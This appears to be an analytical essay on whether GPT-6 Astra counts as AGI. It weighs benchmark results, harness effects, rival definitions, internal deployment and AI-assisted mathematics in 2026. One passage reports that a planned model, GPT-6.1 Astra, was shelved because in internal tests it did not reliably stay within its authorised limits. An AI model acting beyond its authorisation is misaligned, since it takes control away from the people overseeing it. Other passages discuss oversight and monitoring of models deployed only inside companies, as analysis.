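Only evidence that is more likely under one explanation than another could help tell them apart. If Brockman had told colleagues privately that Astra was nowhere near AGI, sincere belief would be much less likely. OpenAI's IPO filing might also help once it becomes public. Investors can sue over false statements in it, so wrongly claiming there that the company has built AGI would be much more expensive than doing so at a briefing. The absence of such a claim would be weaker evidence, because careful lawyers might remove it even if everyone at OpenAI believed it.

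## What tests can show about a claim of AGI

Brockman and Huang did not define AGI in September 2026, but other people have, and anyone can judge GPT-6 Astra by those definitions. Some definitions have a test that Astra has taken. Others have a test but no published result for Astra, or have no finished test.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Its ARC-AGI-3 test consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, about 500 members of the public tried the games before the launch. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who finished it. ARC Prize counts actions because a program could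 get through some levels by trying everything, which would take far more actions than a person needs.

People can solve all of the games in the test. Harvey (2026) reported in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* that the leading models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, Astra scored 62.7% in one set of runs and 99.9% in another.

The model was the same, but the harness (the software around it) was different. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

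ARC Prize ran both versions at six settings of "reasoning effort", which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in OpenAI's harness than with maximum reasoning in the standard one. With reasoning off, OpenAI's harness can't have had much hidden reasoning to preserve, so Astra may have benefited mostly from a fuller record of the game so far.

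ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games on the Standard harness. The Provider Adapter arguably gives Astra conditions more like those of the people in ARC Prize's trials, who did not lose their train of thought between moves, but the resulting score measures Astra and its memory software together. The Next Web reports that a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, scored 30.2% without a harness built by Nvidia and cleared every level with it. If 99.9% were enough to make Astra AGI, Opus 5 in Nvidia's harness would be AGI too, and neither Huang nor Brockman announced that.

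OpenAI's launch page lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two models ran on different harnesses. Sol ran on the Standard harness. OpenAI says in a footnote that Astra ran on the company's own harness with two settings changed, and that the changes do not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still far above Sol's 7.8%.

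A draft that OpenAI sent to reporters before the launch gave 98.6%, and some of them found the later increase suspicious. Both figures are in ARC Prize's table, the lower one at maximum effort and the higher one at "high", so OpenAI may just have replaced one with the other. Its page says it reports the best score at any effort. Choosing the best of six runs hardly matters when all six are above 96%, but it could determine whether a model close to a pass mark passes. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, AI researchers at Stanford, call rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves "benchmaxxing".

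With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games. It now reports that the leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand how a game works.

Astra has therefore shown that it can learn one kind of skill efficiently, but ARC Prize's definition of AGI requires learning any skill a person can learn with similar efficiency. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people learn at work or at home. ARC Prize warned when it launched the test that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. Walsh told Information Age that ARC-AGI-3 measures "a very specific part of AGI", and he doubts there will ever be a single test of something general.

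### Ten areas of ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure generality directly in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by studying how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The list has ten areas: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. Each is worth 10 points, and a system needs all 100 to count as AGI. Graders give the system tasks adapted from human tests, such as recalling a story after a delay or finding a path through a maze.

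GPT-4 scored 27 points and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, because it retained nothing from one conversation to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues call this kind of uneven profile "jagged".

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a response from the same month, objects to adding up the scores for the ten areas because strength in one can hide the complete absence of another. Hendrycks and colleagues concede this, giving the example of a system that scores 90 in total but has no long-term memory. Multiplying the scores would give that system zero, but it would also give GPT-5 zero, the same as a system that can do nothing, so multiplication is a poor way to track progress.

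The equal weights are also arbitrary, as Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. If storing memories counted for 28 points and the other areas for eight each, GPT-5's total would fall from 57 to about 46. The weights affect how far away AGI appears to be, but not whether a system is AGI, because only a system with full marks in every area scores 100, whatever the weights.

In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so there was no official score for Astra or any other model released since. In their scoring, four of the ten points for retrieving memories depend on not making things up, and GPT-5 got none of them. OpenAI reports that Astra hallucinated in 4.2% of cases on an internal test, but Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's documentation does not give the number of questions in that test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 51%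 on its own test, down from 92% for Sol, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra might get most of the four points or none, depending on which result a grader trusted.

Long-term memory storage would be the hardest area to grade. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, Astra can keep notes when it runs out of room for the current conversation and search what came before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe reliance on long conversations and outside searches as "capability contortions", workarounds that give an illusion of generality. But many of their tasks only check whether the system remembers something later, and a system with good notes could pass them. A grader who looks only at the answers might give Astra most of the points for memory, while one who also considers how it remembered might give it none, which would limit its total score to 90. Brockman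 would presumably side with the first grader, since he considers it a detail whether memories are stored in the model or in a file.

Human tests may also not measure the same thing in a machine. As IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* explains, IQ tests often predict how well people do at school and at work, but abilities that occur together in people do not always occur together in AI systems. For example, a person who can solve calculus problems can nearly always remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 could solve the problems without being able to remember the previous day.

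### Levels instead of a pass mark

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a grid called "Levels of AGI" that classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance has five levels. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, "expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. Systems are also either narrow or general. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be general but only emerging. The researchers treat autonomy separately.

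Aguilera Briones (2026) notes in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the leading chatbots of the time reached only the first level, and that what most people mean by AGI corresponds to the second, "Competent AGI". Whether Astra has reached the second level depends on which tasks are included and how many of them a general system must do competently. If Astra beat the median skilled adult at eight tasks out of ten, it would be competent under a rule that requires most tasks, but only emerging, the level below, under one that requires nine. The framework describes what a good set of tests would look like but does not supply the tests.

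Google DeepMind returned to the problem in 2026 with *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which finds that existing tests, including those of Chollet and of Hendrycks and colleagues, do not cover the full range of human thinking and lack solid comparisons with people. The paper offers a new list of abilities and a procedure for comparing AI systems with people on each. Enterprise DNA, a training company, gives the list as perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (awareness of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem-solving and social cognition.

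This list also has ten entries, but it differs considerably from the one in *A Definition of AGI*. It omits mathematics and speed, and it gives social cognition its own entry, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across general knowledge, reasoning and vision. A machine that excelled at mathematics but constantly misread people would score better on the older list. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced the framework in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, along with a public competition to build the tests for it. As of that March, then, the successor to the grid still lacked the tests needed to place a model like Astra.

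Existing collections of tests don't give a stable answer to whether a model is AGI. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score, put Astra at 61, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If such an index measured general ability, Astra would be AGI only if Sol already was. Within a week of Astra's launch, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index with harder tasks, and Astra and Fable 5.1 tied for the lead at 53, though neither model had changed.

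### Single tasks and whole jobs

OpenAI released GDPval, its test closest to the Charter's definition, in 2025. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compared the AI's result with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. GDPval therefore measures how often a model does at least as well as someone paid to do the task.

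OpenAI omitted GDPval from the tables on its launch page for Astra, but several of the roughly 40 results there concern office work. On AutomationBench, which tests AI agents on multistep business procedures across several applications, Astra scored 41.4%, more than twice Sol's 18.1%. The page gives no human score, so the result doesn't show whether Astra already outperforms trained clerks or is still far behind them.

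Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA v2, and Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below Sol on it. The Next Web describes what appears to be the same result as a fall of roughly 80 Elo points. On the usual form of the Elo scale, a gap of that size means judges would prefer Astra's work to Sol's only about 39% of the time. Astra gained about as much on a different test, of long projects in knowledge work. The GDPval-AA result makes it hard to argue that Astra crossed the Charter's threshold and Sol did not, though ranking models against each other does not show whether any of them matches a professional.

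Even an excellent GDPval score wouldn't show that a model can do a whole job, because the test is one-shot. The model receives a clear request with the necessary files and hands in one piece of work. An accountant also has to notice that a client left something out, remember what the two of them agreed in March, and fix problems when the tax office objects. Errors also accumulate over a job. A system that does each step correctly 95% of the time will get all 20 steps of a job right only 36% of the time. If it catches and corrects four out of five of its own errors, that rises to 82%. A one-shot test would measure the 95% but not the ability to correct errors. It could also underrate a model, since a worker who can ask questions usually does better than one who has to guess.

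The Remote Labor Index comes closer to testing whole jobs. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in October 2025, using real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work in place of the freelancer's. The best AI agent tested at the index's release succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. That result is a weak guide to how Astra would do, because it came almost a year before Astra, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months. OpenAI's launch tables do not include the index. The projects are also freelance commissions with a brief and a delivery date, while most jobs are ongoing.

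The evidence therefore does not settle whether Astra is AGI by the Charter's definition. The missing results would be easier to obtain than a survey of every occupation. OpenAI could publish Astra's GDPval score, and outsiders could test it on the freelance projects.

### Older tests and a bet

A week after the launch, the AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. Astra had no results on many of them. The Society had to cite evidence from earlier GPT models for Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain.

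The review also raises the problem of which system to credit. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had helped put it into a form that a computer could check. Someone who credits "OpenAI's AI" with both achievements describes a system more general than any single model. Generality is supposed to be a property of one system, so combining the achievements of different models doesn't show that any one of them is AGI.

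The AGI Society included the ten tasks that Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on at the end of 2024. Marcus and Brundage agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums thread, quotes a comment Marcus wrote when Astra came out, saying that as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the tasks.

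Two of the tasks resemble things Astra has done. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games. But its games are small puzzles, and commercial video games are far bigger and messier. The other is to convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form a computer can check, as Astra did for the Navier–Stokes proof. The bet requires this for arbitrary proofs from the literature, so one success is not enough. Even if a judge counted both tasks, Astra would need six of the remaining eight, which include the Oscar-calibre screenplay.

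### Scoring the definitions themselves

Definitions of AGI disagree. Aguilera Briones, a business researcher in Mexico, proposes a framework called DAF-AGI for judging which of them are fit to settle a public dispute. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria.

1. Testability: competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result.
2. Generality: the definition requires breadth across areas chosen in advance, or success in conditions the system was not prepared for.
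3. Autonomy: the definition states whether the system must set its own goals or may wait for instructions.
4. Comparison: the definition specifies which humans, or what other standard, the system has to match.
5. Stability: the rule keeps its meaning over time, and nobody can change it after seeing the results.

A separate audit, which produces no score, records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies success, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones holds that an author's stake in the verdict does not make a definition wrong but does make it less suitable as a public standard. The audit records that OpenAI wrote the Charter's definition and can revise it internally. Chollet's tests do better because ARC Prize is a nonprofit that publishes each version, though the people who design the tests also control their revision.

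Aguilera Briones then applied rival definitions of AGI to the claim that current AI qualifies because it outperforms a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim could be certified only under a definition based on task performance, and then only for someone who accepted the choice of tasks. He used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the last column of the table updates his results for Astra.

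| Basis of the definition | Example | Verdict on systems of 2024–25 | Evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Better than an educated adult at many tasks | AGI, if one accepts the tasks | AGI on the same condition |
| Economic work | OpenAI's Charter | Undecided without evidence on jobs | Still undecided |
| Levels of ability | Google DeepMind's grid | "Emerging", below what most people call AGI | No agreed tests |
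| Human mental tests | Hendrycks and colleagues | Not AGI | Not graded; memory is in dispute |
| Efficiency of learning | ARC-AGI | Not AGI; 24% for the best 2025 competition entry | 62.7% or 99.9% on a newer test, which its makers do not treat as proof |

The last row has changed most. The 24% was a competition score on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series, and OpenAI reports 95% for Astra on the same test. The scores are not strictly comparable because competition entries had to run on limited computing power, but low scores on ARC-AGI-2 are no longer a reason to reject the claim.

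Aguilera Briones points out that the claim he tested sounds demanding because it compares AI with a well-educated adult, but it covers only the tasks on which AI does well. Hendrycks and colleagues use the same adult as their standard but require AI to match it in all ten areas. A listener may hear the stricter claim when the speaker has evidence only for the looser one.

The framework has weaknesses. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, grouped them and did all the scoring alone, and he says the framework can't be called validated until independent people repeat the exercise. He also wrote the performance-based definition, as a composite of popular arguments, and then marked it down because it didn't specify which humans to compare against. A defender of Astra could write a better definition that is much easier to test, such as "does at least as well as the median professional on 90%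 of these 500 tasks", and could publish the tasks before the model came out.

### The dispute over moving goalposts

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write *A Definition of AGI* but answered Huang in September by pointing to the ten tasks in his bet. The dates do not fit the charge very well, since Marcus made the bet at the end of 2024 and the definition came out in October 2025. He did not invent a harder test after AI had passed an easier one. It is fairer to say that he holds two standards, neither of which Astra has been shown to meet, and that he cited the more demanding one.

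Forrester deserves credit for publishing its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra. It requires an AI to learn new skills, collaborate, and build software tools. At the first stage, which Forrester calls "competent AGI", a system works within a specific domain under close supervision. That is a surprisingly low bar for general intelligence, and such a system would count as a good specialist under most of the other definitions. Forrester also admits that what Astra learns in a session "dies with the run". Part of Forrester's case is that Astra wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. According to ARC Prize, that happened in a separate trial where Astra could run code, which the human players could not.

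Some early standards were harder than today's because they included physical tasks. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted in 1970 machines that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A later test, often attributed to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out physical skills, and so does Mollick.

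Critics reply that AI has repeatedly passed tests without having the ability that the tests were supposed to reveal. OpenAI's own table provides good evidence of this. Sol scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2, which Chollet designed to measure how well a system handles new problems, but only 7.8% when the new problems were games it had to explore. If people had declared in the summer of 2026 that Sol learned like a human because of its 92.5%, its score on the games would have undermined their claim.

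The harness makes this example less clear-cut. Claude Opus 5 had a similar gap, scoring 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, until Nvidia's harness let it clear every level. Opus 5 may already have been able to learn the games but lacked a way to remember what it had learned. If so, the earlier test was not as misleading as it seemed. Whether the claim then holds up depends on whether memory supplied by other software counts as part of the system's ability. The two graders of Astra's long-term memory disagree on the same question.

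Both sides would do better to say beforehand what a pass would mean. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is AGI, and that an AGI would pass a certain test 95% of the time. If models that are not AGI pass it only 5% of the time, a pass raises the chance to 83%. If they pass it half the time, a pass raises it only to 32%. When a model passes and then fails at simple related tasks, people learn that the test was easier to pass without AGI than they had thought. They can reasonably lower their estimate, but this can look the same as moving the goalposts.

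It is less reasonable to promise that a test will be decisive and then withdraw the promise when a machine passes. ARC Prize did not do that, because it said from the start that its test could not prove AGI. The drawback of its position is that a developer can never prove a claim of AGI, because there will always be another test. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, goes further. He lists 23 separate requirements for general intelligence and argues that progress on one cannot make up for the lack of another. But he also makes five predictions and names the results that would prove each one wrong.

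Marcus and Brundage also committed to a standard of eight tasks out of ten. A developer who wants to claim AGI by that standard knows what its model has to do, though people may think the tasks are too hard.

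## Development out of public view: could AGI arrive unnoticed?

Researchers could argue about Astra's scores because OpenAI had released the model and let others test it. AGI could also arrive without such an argument, because progress might be so gradual that no single model stands out, or because a developer might build AGI and keep it for its own use. The events of 2026 fit the first possibility well, but fit the second only for weeks or months at a time.

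### Gradual progress

In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI as Normal Technology in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that nobody should expect a clear moment when AGI arrives. OpenAI had just released o3, which some commentators were already calling AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb, which undeniably worked once it had exploded and affected the war almost at once. They expected AGI to be much harder to identify and to take much longer to have an effect.

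Their main reason is that new technologies take decades to spread. Firms had to invent products, retrain workers and reorganise themselves before electricity and computers could change whole economies. Even during the Industrial Revolution, annual growth averaged less than 3%, and the period was remarkable because that growth continued for so long. A model could therefore meet some definition of AGI and change little outside the laboratory for years.

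Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that anyone could recognise AGI on the day a developer finished it. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply, because researchers can't directly observe whether a model understands the world. If the definition relies on test scores, developers will train for the tests. Whether a system meets the Charter's work-based definition depends as much on the world as on the system. For example, no AI can outperform medical researchers, however capable it is, if society won't let it run experiments on people. They conclude that people can only meaningfully decide in retrospect whether a system was AGI.

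That conclusion holds for people who care mainly about AI's effects, as Narayanan and Kapoor say they do. Someone who defines AGI by ability could test a system as soon as it existed, if there were a good enough test. Narayanan and Kapoor also go too far in writing that a company's declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses. When Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025) publicised the essay that May, a declaration could still have ended some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology.

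The most serious reply to their argument is that a developer whose model can do AI research can use it immediately. The developer already owns the computers, employs the people who know the model best, and doesn't have to persuade a customer or wait for a licence. Its models could then improve very quickly while hospitals and law firms were still deciding whether to buy earlier versions.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI self-improvement to run into limits, such as the cost of computing and the need for real-world data. They also think researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and overlook better ones. But they concede that they could be wrong, and want early warning systems for self-improving AI. They add that definitions of AGI wouldn't provide such a warning, because a system could be AGI without being able to improve itself much, or the reverse.

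Faster research might not shorten the delay much. Suppose developers need two years to build a model that can run a hospital pharmacy, and hospitals need another eight to adopt it. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the total falls from ten years to eight and a half. It falls much further only if better models are also easier to adopt, perhaps because they make fewer mistakes for pharmacists to catch. They might also do much of the work of connecting to the hospital's software, but they couldn't speed up any legislation that adoption requires.

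### Measuring a gradual change

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests in its Capabilities Index. Astra scored 167, two points more than Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The highest score has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since 2024, so two points is about seven weeks of progress at that rate. The index alone gives no reason to date the start of an "AGI era" to September 2026.

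A combined index can also hide a jump in one ability. Astra did far better than its predecessor on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, but even a gain that large on one kind of task may hardly move an average of many. If models needed only one more ability to reach AGI, such as learning from experience, the index might rise by just its usual few points in the month a model acquired it.

Another measure that has reached its limit is the "time horizon" estimated by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026, but METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR might therefore be unable to distinguish a model that can manage 20-hour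 tasks from a successor that can manage 200-hour tasks. A break in the trend could go unmeasured even if both models were on public sale.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers use their models for their own work before releasing them, and sometimes without ever releasing them, which is called internal deployment. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in its 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist inside companies first, "and maybe exclusively". Apollo reasons that good AI researchers are scarce, so a model that does their work helps a company build a better model, which then does more of the work. Competitors and regulators see little of this process. Apollo worries that governments may not work out what rules they need until it is too late to make them.

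The first half of Apollo's prediction was bound to come true, since a company has to build a model before it can release it. The second half requires the company to have a reason to keep the model back. A company can usually sell a model and use it internally as well, so withholding it makes sense only if selling it would do some harm, such as helping rivals or criminals, or using up chips that the company wants for research.

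Several developers held back strong models in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview. It said that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that defenders needed time to repair their systems. That reason is enough to explain the restriction. The restriction was also public, since Anthropic announced the model by name and described what it could do.

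OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, the one behind the proposed Navier–Stokes solution, comes closer to a quiet arrival. According to the AGI Society, OpenAI described it as more capable than Astra. If either model was AGI, the unreleased one is therefore the stronger candidate. OpenAI disclosed the Navier–Stokes result within days of Astra's launch, so it almost certainly had the more capable model when Brockman suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to Astra. The model was still unreleased on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that the model had written.

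OpenAI's reason for keeping that model internal is less clear than Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos. The model may have been unfinished or too expensive to run for millions of people, or OpenAI may have wanted more time for safety tests. Concealment is unlikely to have been the main reason, because OpenAI publicised the model's results within weeks. However, OpenAI chose which results to publicise, and mathematical skill is an impressive and fairly harmless ability to reveal.

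OpenAI also planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. The public learned of the decision from the Wall Street Journal, which reported on 28 September that OpenAI made it because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. Live Science also attributes the decision to safety concerns. That reason is enough to explain the decision, and shelving a flagship product would be an expensive way for a company preparing to sell shares to hide something. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the AI newsletter thezvi.

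The best example of real concealment concerns encryption. On 2 December the US National Security Agency announced that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems now in use. According to WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, the head of the internet company Cloudflare said he had been briefed, called it "a big deal", and said he couldn't yet give all the details. Two days before the NSA's announcement, Anthropic had described a new theoretical attack found with unreleased Claude models. It said the attack was not currently practical.

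Security is a convincing reason for this silence, since publishing a method for breaking encryption would help anyone who has stolen encrypted files. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* adds that thieves might steal such discoveries from the AI companies. The agencies also said that recent advances did not pose an immediate and widespread threat. The companies kept only the details of their findings secret, so outsiders could know that unreleased models had important new abilities but could not judge how strong those abilities were.

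### Milestones that developers grade themselves

When a model stays inside a company, outsiders depend largely on the company's own account of it. In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both wrote this definition and measured the system against it. A person had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that took the system's agents four to eight hours. The definition allows for human direction, but OpenAI would have missed the milestone if it had defined an intern as someone who can be left alone for a day.

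Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, and a different grader might put the August figure at 15% or 35%. But grading error is unlikely to explain the whole increase unless the grading also changed.

If the index is roughly right, AI spread through one workplace in six months, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades to spread through the economy. They could fairly answer that adoption is easiest at the company that built the model. The index therefore supports the claim that AI research can move faster than other industries, but it provides little evidence of when those industries will follow.

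OpenAI disclosed a more technical measure on 22 November, when its chief scientist, Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts tokens in text it did not see in training. If the model gives the token that actually comes next a probability *p*, it scores −ln *p* for that token, and the average over all tokens is its log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero.

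These figures are easier to interpret as probabilities, so the third column of the table gives the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct token. The conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | Ability that OpenAI associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
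| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Internal mathematics model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| A future model | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

On this account, about ten percentage points separate a chatbot from a system that settles long-standing mathematical questions. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance which abilities would appear at which level. This is a different kind of quiet arrival, in which the measured quantity improves smoothly but important abilities appear without warning.

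Perplexity can miss large gains in capability. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. In those years OpenAI taught its models to reason at length before answering, which made them far more capable. Pachocki acknowledges that such reasoning doesn't lower perplexity. Someone who tracked only perplexity would have thought that OpenAI made little progress for most of that period.

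Perplexity could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the growth in mathematical ability. Nearly everything about AI models improved over these years, so almost any two measures would correlate. The researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's graph is partly an artefact of the company's measurement method. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens, which can change the perplexity score even if the model is no better.

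The test data is a snapshot of OpenAI's own code, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Microsoft could, because OpenAI gave it permission to use the data and Microsoft's models divide text the same way OpenAI's do. Microsoft reported 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, about the same as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. This shows that two companies can compare models on this measure if they cooperate, though it isn't an audit of OpenAI's figures.

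Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* says that developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki admits that publishing them gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. A company trying to hide its progress would be unlikely to publish them, and the newsletter notes that the graph even includes an internal model better than GPT-6.2. But Pachocki was also promoting a rule that developers would agree not to go below certain levels of perplexity until they can monitor their models better. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) reports that he did not specify who would judge the monitoring or how.

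### The mathematics of autumn 2026

Mathematics became the clearest case of an AI ability that nearly everyone recognised. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Bernhard Riemann's 1859 claim about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. He says he steered the research towards a promising approach, but that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

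Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, rather than a conventional proof. No person could read it all, so mathematicians had to decide whether they trusted the checking. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published a day later by the volunteers and organisations behind Lean and its main library, Mathlib, declared full confidence in the proof on four grounds.

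1. The code contains the right statement of the hypothesis. Experts had already examined and agreed on this statement as part of Mathlib.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people confirmed this on their own computers.
3. The code proves that statement and not some easier one that resembles it. Two independent tools compared them and found that they matched.
4. Every step is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the whole proof.

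Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains why checking one computer program's work with another isn't circular. Claude is a statistical system that can make things up, while Lean's checker is a small program that mechanically applies the rules of logic. The checker could have a bug, but separately written checkers are unlikely to share it. Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a log of his own checks and reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, an Anthropic product, but Anthropic did not write the checkers that accepted the proof.

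VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that a shorter version of about 76,000 lines has since also passed several independent checks. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as open in late November. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the institute requires publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years. The listing therefore reflects the institute's rules, not doubt about the proof.

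Other results of that autumn are much less certain.

| Result | Made public | Role of AI | How far people have checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes problem | September | Unreleased OpenAI model produced the proof; Astra put it into checkable form | Still under independent scrutiny on 10 September |
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October | The same unreleased model wrote them | Many have Lean proofs; OpenAI says the others could contain errors |
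| Defining the Standard Model of particle physics on a grid | 15 November | Astra did the detailed proof from a physicist's strategy | Lean code accompanies the proof; major physical questions remain open |
| Riemann Hypothesis | 20 November | Claude, working with Alpöge | Several independent checkers accept the proof |
| VP and VNP are different | 23 November | Claude and an OpenAI system, separately | Lean accepts both proofs; doubt remains about Anthropic's statement of the problem |
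| A quantum theory of gravity | 25 November | Astra, working with a physicist on OpenAI's staff | Unverified and disputed |

VP and VNP are classes of algebraic problems. The conjecture that they differ means roughly that some polynomials are easy to describe but take impractically many steps to compute. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but it can't check whether that statement is what mathematicians meant. Anthropic admitted that only "AI readers" had judged whether the two matched. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis didn't have this weakness because people had agreed on the statement beforehand.

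The gravity paper may be as original as any of the proofs, but it is harder to verify. No program can certify a theory of physics, so experts will have to read the paper and argue about it. VentureBeat reports that it runs to 83 pages and that its author used about 400 million tokens working with Astra. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist behind the Standard Model result, called his own work with Astra "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

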